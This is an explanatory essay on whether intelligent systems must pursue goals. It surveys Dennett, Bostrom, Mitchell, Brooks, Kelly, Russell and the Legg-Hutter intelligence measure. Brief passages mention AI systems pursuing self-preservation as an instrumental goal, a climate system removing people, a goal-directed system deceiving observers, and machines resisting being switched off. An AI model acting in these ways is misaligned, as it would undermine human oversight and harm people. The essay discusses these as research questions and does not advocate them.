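# Misconceptions about intelligence, and whether intelligent systems must pursue goals

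## What it means for a system to have a goal

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), a goal is an outcome that a system acts to bring about. Researchers disagree about whether an intelligent system must have goals, and whether current AI systems have any beyond the tasks people give them.

The disagreement matters because much writing about the future of AI, including many forecasts about superintelligence, assumes a single agent that grows more capable while keeping its own aims. An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal, and a superintelligence is a system that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Critics regard the assumption as a misconception carried over from humans and other animals, which have both intelligence and wants. Other researchers reply that a sufficiently competent system will have goals, whatever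 its designers intended.

The disagreement is partly about words. People say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees and that a chess program wants to win, but they may mean quite different things by "wants". It helps to look at a few systems, from simple to complex, and ask whether each has a goal, whose goal it is, and whether the goal remains after the task ends.

### A thermostat and a chess program

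A household thermostat switches the boiler on when the room falls below a set temperature and off when the room reaches it. We can predict this behaviour by supposing that the thermostat wants the room at that temperature. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) called this method the intentional stance. It involves treating a thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and expecting it to act accordingly. Dennett held that having beliefs and desires is just being a system whose behaviour this method reliably predicts.

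Dennett's account seems to give everything a goal. He admitted that even a lectern behaves exactly as if it wanted above all to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believed it was already there. He answered that supposing this doesn't help us predict anything, since we already knew the lectern would do nothing. A thermostat barely qualifies as having a goal. An engineer who knows its mechanism can do without the supposition, and the same mechanism could be attached to a tank to regulate the water, so nothing inside it concerns heat in particular. Dennett then imagined adding an eye that could pick out shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do and makes it more natural to describe its states as beliefs about this room. On his account, there is no sharp line between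 systems that have goals and systems that lack them.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed a stricter test, under which an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it would not adjust to a wider pipe. If someone replaced a thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder. Had the designers known about the cooler, they would have made the thermostat switch it on when the room was warm. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only when it is taken together with the process that created it. The goal belongs to the designers and the householder, and the thermostat does nothing to preserve the old setting when somebody turns the dial.

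A chess program is easier to describe as having a goal. It examines sequences of moves and replies, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move with the best prospects. An opponent cannot trace all that calculation, but can reason, as in Dennett's example, that the program will not take a knight because it would then lose a rook. Even when this reasoning does not identify a single move, it narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering. If the program is given new rules under which the checkmated player wins, it will adapt by playing towards its own checkmate. A program that only looked up stored replies would keep playing as before and lose, even if the two had played identically under the old rules.

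Winning is still the programmers' goal, which they wrote into the scoring. It also applies only to moves on the board. The program does not look for opponents, practise between games, or resist when someone closes the window on a game it is winning.

### A translation model

Machine translation shows more clearly that a system can have a skill without having a goal. A translation model is a neural network, made of layers of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections, called weights, change during training whenever the model makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) links significant gains in translation to a network design called the transformer, which helps a model focus on the parts of the input that matter most, such as the words that determine a sentence's meaning.

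Saying that the translation model aims at a faithful translation predicts its output fairly well, but it adds little to saying that the model translates. The model does not choose a sentence because of what will happen when someone reads it. If the reader misunderstands, it does not try again, and if every correct translation set off a fire alarm, the translations would stay the same. Developers could retrain the model to avoid the alarm, but then they would be the ones adapting. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that in most systems that learn by trial and error, the training process adapts, but the finished system, with its weights frozen, generally does not. Any goal here belongs to the developers and the user, and the model retains nothing of it after finishing the sentence.

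Translation takes considerable competence, so the example is evidence against any simple link between competence and goals. It is harder to judge whether the example extends to tasks like running a project, which takes many steps and involves surprises along the way, because a translator has the complete sentence from the start and needs to give only one answer.

### How a language model is made

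A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. If a model has a lasting goal, that goal must have formed during one of these stages.

In pre-training, developers adjust the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an immense body of material, much of it from the internet. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, whether a recipe or a villain's speech. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggested in its *persona selection model* that language models resemble actors or authors who can simulate a vast range of characters, and that the assistant users meet is one of those characters. If that is right,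 goals could enter the model along with the characters it learns from human writing, before anyone trains it to do a job.

Next, in instruction training, developers train the base model on requests paired with good replies, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text with more questions.

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the method with a thermostat that at first switches the heater on and off at random. Over many attempts, it earns more reward when it heats a cold room and leaves a warm one alone. It might settle on the rule of turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. An ordinary thermostat is built to follow the same rule. The rule doesn't refer to the reward or the trial and error used in training, so a system trained with reward does not necessarily seek reward.

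Developers mainly reward language models for answers that people prefer or for answers that pass an automatic check, such as a correct mathematical solution or working code. Automatic checks favour whatever gets the task finished, so they are a plausible source of persistence.

There is little evidence on how the training stages interact. In one set of experiments, Anthropic trained Claude on documents about its constitution, the company's statement of the principles Claude should follow, and on fictional stories in which AIs behave admirably. The material looked like ordinary pre-training text and contained no demonstrations of the desired behaviour. The model still behaved better, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. Training on a small set of chats about ethical dilemmas also cut misbehaviour to zero in a test where the model used tools on its own, though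 the chats involved no tools. These results suggest that reinforcement learning is not the only stage that shapes lasting dispositions. But they concern conduct in one developer's tests, and a disposition to behave well in a dilemma does not amount to a goal that the model pursues.

### A language model run as an agent

On its own, a language model returns text. To turn it into an agent, developers surround it with software, called scaffolding, that lets it use tools and feeds the results back. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) describes how this works in Codex, the company's coding agent. The software puts the user's request in a prompt with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software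 runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times before the model writes its final message.

When asked to repair a program, such an agent may run the tests, read the error, edit a file and run the tests again. If an edit makes things worse, it can try something else. Its weights do not change, but each result is added to its prompt, so it adapts during the run, which the translation model cannot do. Users can best predict its behaviour by assuming that it is trying to repair the program. In that sense, it has a goal as clearly as the chess program does.

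The goal of a large language model (LLM) agent comes from outside the agent. Users often specify it in ordinary language. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) settled on the definition "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He considered adding that a user sets the goal but decided against it, because one model can now set goals for another.

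In Codex, Bolin explained, each request to the model is stateless, so the software resends the whole conversation every time, or a condensed version once it grows too long. The goal lasts as long as that text does, and meanwhile the same weights may be handling a stranger's unrelated request. However, developers can give an agent long-term memory through extra tools, as Willison noted, and an aim that one run writes into a file could guide the next. Whatever training has put into the weights is also present in every run without being restated. Willison wrote that people form their own goals and intentions, and that AI agents "can do nothing of the sort". He offered no test for this, and a remark from September 2025 cannot settle the question for later systems.

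### Kinds of goal

An assigned goal is a target that a user, designer or prompt gives a system for a task. A system's own goal is an aim that it keeps and acts on across tasks without anyone assigning it each time. The thermostat, the chess program and the translation model have assigned goals at most. The language model agent certainly has assigned goals, but whether it has any of its own is disputed.

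Computer scientists drew a similar line long before language models. In *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) called a coffee cup an agent while it holds somebody's coffee. The purpose belongs to the drinker, and the cup is only an object again when it serves nobody. They reserved the word "autonomous" for agents that generate goals from motivations. Their example is a factory robot that fits tyres to cars but, when its power runs low, may drop that goal and form a new one, to recharge. Designers gave the robot its motivations, as evolution and upbringing gave people theirs. For predicting what a system will do, where an aim came from matters less than whether the system keeps pursuing it without being asked. By that standard, even a modest aim such as recharging can be a system's own goal.

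Systems also differ in how much of their behaviour their goals explain. A system is goal-directed to the extent that an observer can predict its behaviour well by assuming it chooses actions to bring about some outcome. It is fully goal-directed if one stable set of aims organises everything it does, as if it were maximising a single utility function, a rule that assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes.

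These distinctions are independent of each other. During a game, a chess program is about as goal-directed as a system can be, but its only goal is assigned. A person has many goals of her own but is far from fully goal-directed. She may save for a pension and still buy shoes on impulse. An agent built on a language model may work persistently on a repair for hours, but showing that a single aim guides all its work would require separate evidence.

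### Three claims that people run together

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) set out two ideas that recur throughout the debate. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can go together with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent seeks for its own sake. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Bostrom did not think of these means as urges, and pointed out that people file tax returns without having a "drive" to do so.

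Both theses are about agents that already have final goals. The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and final goals are possible, and Bostrom noted that it does not imply that any particular combination is easy to build. Neither thesis implies that a capable system must have a final goal. That claim needs a separate argument, which people often skip when they move from a definition of intelligence to a prediction about future machines, or from the prediction to a description of present ones.

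Under this definition, intelligence means achieving goals. Bostrom used a similar one for his purposes, taking intelligence to be roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends. No experiment can refute a definition, but researchers can judge it by whether it classifies cases sensibly, including the translation model, and helps them explain and predict. Someone who accepts this definition can still hold that a person assigned every goal an AI system achieves.

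The claim that any sufficiently capable system will acquire goals of its own is a prediction, and much of it concerns systems that nobody has built yet. The evidence is therefore indirect and consists of reasoning about what training rewards, mathematical results about consistent choice, and trends across successively more capable models. One highly capable system without goals of its own would count heavily against the prediction, but a defender could always reply that the system was not capable enough. This makes the claim hard to test until its supporters specify how capable a system must be.

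Researchers can test whether today's systems already have goals of their own, but the result would not settle whether intelligent systems must pursue goals. Current models might have picked up aims from human writing even if capability itself produces none, or they might lack aims only because they are not yet capable enough for aims to appear. The most direct evidence about current systems comes from changing the task, the instructions and the apparent consequences, and seeing whether some aim persists through all the changes.

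Observed behaviour may not be enough to tell whether a system has a goal. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* treats goal-directedness as a range of behaviours, but adds that researchers will probably need to know how a system works internally, since that may be the only practical way to predict what it will do. The system's training data and learning method are also evidence. A reader objected that a goal-directed system could temporarily adopt any behaviour, for instance to deceive. The essay's author replied that such a system must eventually act on its goal to achieve it, but was unsure whether anyone could detect the deception before then.

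## The mistakes critics find in common thinking about AI

Critics have long complained that people are too quick to draw conclusions about what a machine is like from what it does. Several have published lists of these mistakes. Most warn against attributing too much to machines, but at least one warns against attributing too little, and both sides use the word "goal".

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) described four fallacies that she thought helped explain why AI research keeps swinging between overconfidence and disappointment. Three are about how people judge machines, and the fourth, that intelligence is all in the brain, is about the role of the body. Her list overlaps with earlier ones by the writer Kevin Kelly (2017), who attacked the assumptions behind superhuman AI, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017), who described errors in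 predicting AI's future. All three used examples of things machines could not do at the time. Many of those examples are now out of date, so the critics' advice has to be justified without them.

### From one achievement to general intelligence

Mitchell's first fallacy is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so any impressive program counts as progress towards general intelligence. Commentators hailed the chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution. IBM described its Watson system in similar terms, and others called OpenAI's text generator GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had criticised the same belief as the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making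 progress towards landing on the moon.

Among Mitchell's examples, the chess program Deep Blue led to nothing much like general intelligence, but GPT-3 belongs to the same line of models as OpenAI's current GPT-6.2 Astra, which can handle arithmetic, sarcasm, photographs and charts without retraining for each. In hindsight GPT-3 does look like a step toward general intelligence, although its performance in 2021 could not have shown this. That depended on whether the method behind it would carry over to other tasks, and an impressive result on one task is little evidence of that.

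Brooks described a related error, confusing performance with competence. If a stranger tells us that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume the stranger also knows what shape a Frisbee is and whether it is edible. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could produce the caption but could not answer such questions. Brooks also wrote that no program understood a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. Today's models answer questions about pictures, and coding agents such as Codex find and fix bugs.

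The advice has held up better than the examples, and it now applies to both the successes and the failures of AI. Language models have helped to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, yet they still sometimes miscount the mugs in a picture. We would be wrong to assume that they can count mugs because they helped with the proof, or that their counting mistakes mean they cannot do mathematics.

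People make the same leap about goals. A chess program has a goal only within the game, but because all its moves serve that goal, people are tempted to see it as an early version of a machine that would pursue one aim in everything it did.

### What is easy for people

Mitchell's second fallacy is to assume that what is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for machines. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said instead that "easy things are hard". The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He argued that perception and movement had been refined over a very long period of evolution, so people perceive and move without noticing the work involved. Deliberate reasoning evolved recently, and it feels difficult because we are bad at it.

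In 2021 Mitchell's examples of things that are hard for machines included holding a conversation and making sense of a scene. Conversation has since become routine for language models. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, test the rest directly in *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers kept an original only if at least three out of four people solved it without tools and at least one of five leading models failed it at least once in four tries. They then put every question six times to each of 18 models, most of them released after the questions were finished.

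The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each, which takes sixteen correct answers. The same five models averaged 86% on that measure. The standard is strict because if a model gets a question right on five of its six tries, there is only a one-in-three chance that four tries picked at random are all correct.

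However, most of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell on a few questions that it got wrong every time. It was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had been scattered at random, it would have given sixteen correct answers in a row about 70% of the time, but it did so 92% of the time.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models, and most of them were misjudged positions or miscounted objects. Human volunteers, by contrast, did best on visual questions and worst on mathematical and rule-following ones, which the models almost always solved. Giving the models more time to reason helped unevenly. It raised the consistency score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on visual ones. We would expect this from Moravec's explanation if perception depends little on deliberate thought.

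The pattern Mitchell described is still there, but it is much weaker. People answered about 91% of the final original questions correctly on a single try, and 12 of the 18 models scored higher than that on the exam as a whole, even though the researchers had picked questions that people could solve and that models had failed. Because of this selection, the exam shows where models are weak but gives little evidence of how often they fail in ordinary use.

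Models are not behind people at every visual task. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgement, GPT-6 Astra was right 94% of the time on relations such as which object is closer, and people were right 87% of the time. On questions that involved a distance threshold, such as how many objects lie near another, the model scored 86% and people scored 71%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough, but it goes against any general claim that machines lag at perceiving space.

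Mitchell warns that the effort a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it will be for a machine, and this is still useful advice. It also applies to goals. In Codex, an assigned goal lasts only while the surrounding software keeps resending it. People naturally assume that a machine clever enough to plan would keep an intention from one day to the next, because they do so themselves with hardly any effort.

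### Forecasts of speed and power

Brooks was mostly concerned with predictions. He began with the futurist Roy Amara's rule that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. He also argued that people who work with software expect new machines to spread much faster than they do. Copying a program costs almost nothing, but cars and factory equipment stay in use for decades.

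Mitchell opened her paper with failed forecasts for 2020, including *Business Insider*'s prediction that 10 million self-driving cars would be on the road. Brooks had warned in 2017 that deploying them would take decades. He pointed out that a German research van had driven itself along 20 kilometres of public freeway in 1987.

Driverless cars have since arrived on a modest scale. By September 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, was offering driverless rides in 14 US cities, according to Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day, according to regulators' data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Its cars drove nearly half of their miles there without a passenger. In *Four Time Scales for Technology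 Development and Deployment*, Brooks acknowledged that Waymo led the US market but called its scale tiny compared with the number of cars in San Francisco alone. He added that the Waymo he took the night before had failed to bring him to his house.

Cars have learned to drive themselves, so anyone who took the missed deadlines of 2020 to mean that they could not was wrong. Brooks had made the narrower claim that hardware spreads slowly, which has held up well. That claim is a weaker guide to coding agents, because they run on computers that already exist, though Brooks now argues that software also typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely. Self-driving cars have also mastered something people find easy without acquiring any obvious aims of their own. A robotaxi steers persistently through traffic to a destination the passenger chooses.

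Another error Brooks identifies is what he called exponentialism, the assumption that exponential growth will continue. The storage in a $400 iPod doubled annually, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate, a 2017 model would have held about 160,000 gigabytes. The best iPhone that year held 256, because customers had stopped asking for more once the device could hold all their music. A trend can also run into a physical limit, or turn out never to have been exponential. Forecasters therefore have to explain what would keep a trend in AI going, although none of this shows that any particular trend will stop.

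Brooks called another error "imagining magic." If someone handed Isaac Newton an iPhone, he would not know its limits and might think it could run forever without charging. Brooks complained that people likewise describe future AI as if it had no limits. If nobody can say what such a system could not do, no evidence can count against claims about it. The prediction that sufficiently capable systems will acquire goals has the same weakness until someone defines "sufficiently."

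He also objected to what he called Hollywood scenarios, in which a superintelligence suddenly appears in a world otherwise just like ours. He expected people to meet many weaker, merely annoying machines first, and to adjust. The phrase "an AI" bothered him too, because it suggests that all AI consists of autonomous agents, though a translation model, for example, isn't one.

Kevin Kelly's target was the expectation of superhuman AI as a whole. He thought it rested on five assumptions:

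- AI is already becoming smarter than us at an exponential rate.
- It will become a general-purpose intelligence like our own.
- Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon.
- Intelligence can expand without limit.
- A superintelligence could solve most of our problems.

He held that there was no evidence for any of them, and he denied that intelligence is a single quantity that can go up.

His objection to general-purpose AI has held up worst. He argued that because engineers always face trade-offs, a mind that does everything will do nothing very well, and he predicted hundreds of specialised AIs, "none that will be general purpose". But current language models do many things, some of them extremely well. He also complained in 2017 that only the resources going into AI were growing exponentially, and that the experts he asked could not give him a measure of intelligence that showed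 such growth. This complaint concerned the measurements available then, so it needs rechecking whenever researchers produce new ones.

Kevin Kelly argued that a machine built from a material as different from brain tissue as silicon would think differently from us, at least at any useful speed. He may be right, but a system could outperform people without thinking like them. Kelly also argued that intelligence is probably finite because nothing physical is infinite. An article in IEEE Spectrum, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, put this among the arguments that hardly merit refutation. A finite limit would be reassuring only if it lay close to human ability. Kelly suggested that it might, but he offered no evidence.

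Kevin Kelly's last point is the most useful. It is a criticism of what he called "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody can work out how cells age by reading every published paper and thinking hard, because the answer depends on experiments, and cells grow at their own pace. AI's recent successes in mathematics show how fast progress can be when a problem requires almost nothing but thinking. They do not contradict Kelly's point, since a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check each step. Kelly expected AI to speed up science considerably, and he conceded that he could be wrong about the rest.

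### Human words for programs

Mitchell's third fallacy comes from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), he complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then misled people, above all themselves, into thinking the programs did what the names described. He called such names wishful mnemonics. He suggested that a programmer with a main loop called UNDERSTAND should rename it G0034 and see whether anyone could still be persuaded that it carried out some part of understanding. The paper mocked three bad habits in all, and Jocelyn Ireson-Paine notes in a summary of it that McDermott admitted to having them himself.

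Mitchell found the habit still common decades later. An IBM executive announced that Watson could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind said that "AlphaGo's goal is to beat the best human players", referring to the company's Go program. Mitchell accepted that such phrases may be shorthand, and that DeepMind's scientists know AlphaGo does not have goals the way humans do. But she thought the shorthand misleads the public and may shape how even experts see their systems. Brooks made a similar complaint about "suitcase words", Minsky's term for words that carry many meanings. His list of verbs that mean far less when applied to machines includes "intend" and "plan".

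Mitchell extended the criticism to the names of tests. Many tests named for a skill contain statistical patterns that let a machine find the right answers without having that skill. By 2021, machines had beaten human scores on a test with "reading comprehension" in its name, and headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading.

The variants in *Humanity's First Exam* offer some protection against this, because a shortcut that works on one question may not work on a similar one. The results suggest Mitchell's caution is still needed. When one of the 12 best models failed any question in a group of four, it usually failed only one. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but rarely failed the other three. For models, "object counting" describes a type of question better than it describes an ability that a model either has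 or lacks, whereas we would normally expect a person who can count the objects in one picture to manage a similar picture.

McDermott's test can also be applied to the word "goal". Suppose a program has a variable called GOAL, and we rename it G0034. To show that it works as a goal, we would have to find that changing its value changes the outcome the program works toward, and that the program finds another route when the usual one is blocked. The scoring rule in a chess program passes this test, but a line of text reading "win the game" would fail if it had no effect on the moves. McDermott's complaint was that researchers skipped this step, which leaves open whether some programs would pass.

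### The myth that machines cannot have goals

The Future of Life Institute, which works to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, has published a list that warns mainly against the opposite errors. *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* rejects both the certainty that superhuman AI will arrive this century and the certainty that it won't. It illustrates the second error with the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction. It also says that people who worry about AI are worried about very competent systems whose goals differ from ours, not about machines becoming conscious or evil, or about robots in particular.

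The institute therefore counts "machines can't have goals" among the myths. Its example is a heat-seeking missile, whose behaviour we can explain most simply by saying that it has the goal of hitting a target. The missile would be just as dangerous to someone it was chasing whether or not it felt any sense of purpose.

Mitchell's and the Future of Life Institute's claims are compatible, although they seem to accuse people of opposite mistakes. Mitchell denies that AlphaGo has goals in the way humans do. The institute says that machines have goals "in the narrow sense" of behaving in a goal-oriented way. A heat-seeking missile is goal-directed in this sense, since it turns when its target turns, but its goal was assigned. Engineers built it to follow heat, somebody launched it, and it has no goal beyond that flight.

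People go wrong when they draw more from either claim than it supports. Even if AlphaGo has no human-like goals, machines' goals can still be harmful. An assigned goal can do a lot of damage, as the missile shows, and so can a badly chosen one. Mitchell quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a climate-control system that is told to restore carbon dioxide to its old level and whose solution is to get rid of the people. Brooks dismissed such stories, arguing that a machine clever enough to subvert human society would understand the problems it was causing. But he did not explain why a machine that understood people's objections would care about them.

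The missile example refutes the claim that machines cannot have goals, but it is not evidence for the much stronger claim that a more intelligent machine would develop goals that nobody gave it.

*Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) records a fifth fallacy that Mitchell described at a workshop that year. It is the idea that we can describe intelligence "purely", leaving out the limitations and goals of the agent that has it. Human learning depends on motives such as curiosity and on aims such as cooperation. Mitchell thought it too hasty to treat these as human quirks, because any general intelligence might need something like them.

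The institute ties intelligence to goals more directly when it says that a superintelligent AI is "by definition very good at attaining its goals", whatever they are. The missile is an observed case of goal-directed behaviour, but this statement makes having goals part of the definition of superintelligence.

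## Intelligence defined as success at achieving goals

The Future of Life Institute calls a superintelligent AI good at attaining its goals "by definition", relying on a definition that many AI researchers share. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, gave a well-known version in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), where he called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". He added that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees.

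The word "computational" keeps this definition from counting everything that helps with goals, including wealth, as intelligence. *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* gives the example of a billion dollars, which would have helped almost anyone achieve most of their goals, in any job or country, at any time from 1900 to 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly restricted his own definition to "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". He noted that "a goal" is shorthand, since a real agent trades several goals off against each other.

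Supporters like this definition partly because it applies widely. An IQ score compares a person with other people, so it means little for a dog or a chess program, but a tester can give either one a task and see how well it does. Crosby and Shevlin argued in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that giving weight to task success also fits the way we already talk about animals and human experts. Supporters also like that researchers can count successes, which lets them state the definition mathematically.

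### Russell's standard model

Stuart Russell calls the engineering version of this idea the standard model of AI. As Russell (2022) describes it in *If We Succeed*, a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. People define the objective, and the machine finds a way to achieve it. A route planner, for example, receives a destination and a rule that assigns a number to each step, and looks for the route with the lowest total. Russell traces the idea back to Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and take the end for granted.

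In this model, people supply the goals. Wladawsky-Berger (2022), summarising Russell's argument, wrote that machines have no objectives of their own, so people have to define them. Russell fears that machines could take control of the world while pursuing objectives "that we ourselves have inserted". He sees no need to suppose that a machine would spontaneously generate new ones.

Russell nevertheless calls the standard model a mistake. He thinks the definition is reasonable for humans but caused problems when researchers applied it to machines, because people can rarely specify what they want completely and correctly. He would rather build machines that pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. Such a machine would have no incentive to stop people from switching it off. His objection concerns what we should build, so it doesn't refute the definition as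 an account of what intelligence is.

He also doubts that a single scale of intelligence makes sense for machines, because a search engine has excellent memory but no ability to plan, and the opposite is true of a chess program.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

McCarthy wrote in 2007 that nobody yet had a solid definition of intelligence that did not depend on comparison with humans. The same year, Legg and Hutter tried to supply one in *Universal Intelligence*. They condensed psychologists' definitions into one phrase, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and their definition puts every system on a single scale. François Chollet, who proposed a rival measure based on learning, observed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that this phrase combines skill at particular tasks with generality.

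To make the phrase exact, Legg and Hutter needed a way to tell any system its goal. Experimenters can't explain a task to a rat, so they reward it with food when it does the right thing. Legg and Hutter used numerical rewards in the same way. The system sends an action to its environment, which in turn sends back an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

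A system's score is the sum of its results in every possible environment, with more weight on the simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the system. The formula treats it as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and produces the next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that produces observations and rewards in response to the system's actions.
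- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the system can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a reference machine, an idealised computer capable of running any program.
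- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means "add up the results", and Υ is the total, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

Complexity in this sense depends little on length. A string of a trillion zeros is simple because a very short program can print it, but a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.

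Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, since there are infinitely many. They gave more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. With these weights, a system that guesses as people do will earn more reward on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

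Nobody can calculate a system's exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter offered the formula as a definition and left a practical test to later work, which might try systems on a large random sample of environments.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits, and two systems, A and B.

| Complexity | Weight | A's reward | B's reward | Added to A's score | Added to B's score |
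|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.003 | 0.028 |
| Total | | | | 0.253 | 0.253 |

B's unweighted average is 0.73, far higher than A's 0.40. But the simplest environment has eight times the weight of the most complex one, so A's lead in the simplest environment exactly cancels B's lead in the other two.

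The complexities depend on the reference machine, so changing the machine can change which system scores higher, even if the systems themselves stay the same. Chess, for example, could take fewer bits to describe on a machine with a built-in command for setting up a chessboard. If the third environment takes 3 bits to describe instead of 5, its weight rises to 0.125 and B leads by 0.34 to 0.26. If it takes 7 bits, A leads by 0.25 to 0.23.

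Legg and Hutter acknowledged this problem but expected it to be minor for highly intelligent machines, provided the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any policy a computer could follow, even "do nothing", there is some reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as we like. They did this by choosing a machine that puts nearly all the weight on one environment, which behaves normally while the system follows the policy but gives no further reward once the system departs from it. Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural.

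The measure also gives much more weight to environments that are easy to describe. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet a system's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. Legg and Hutter wondered whether humans would score very well, since much of the brain specialises in handling information from the human senses.

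Nobody should therefore treat a Legg-Hutter score as an objective ranking of real systems.

These doubts concern the weights, but the question about goals depends on where the reward comes from, which the weights do not affect.

### Whether a high scorer needs goals

Legg and Hutter allowed that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" even if it had no objective to apply its intelligence to. They set this case aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical consequences. That is a good reason to include goals in a measure of intelligence, but it does not show that intelligence requires them.

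In the formula, the reward comes from the environment, which in a test means the examiner. Legg and Hutter considered putting the reward inside the system, as pain is inside a person, but a system with complete control over its own reward could award itself the maximum. The formula applies to any system, so even a program that acts at random gets a score, though a low one.

Leike and Hutter proved that a fixed table of responses could score very well on a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less. The table would store what the best possible system would do in every situation up to a certain step. After that it could repeat one action forever, because the remaining rewards would hardly affect the total. Such a table would be huge. If the environment could send ten different signals at each step, covering just 20 steps would take more than 10^20 entries. Legg and Hutter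 had already said that they count a system as intelligent if it solves a huge range of problems, however it does so.

The table would be goal-directed until its entries ran out, since an observer could predict its responses by assuming that it was pursuing the reward. But it would not weigh outcomes, and whoever filled it in would have done all the planning. A high score therefore shows that a system behaves as if it were pursuing the goals the examiner assigned, but not whether it has goals of its own.

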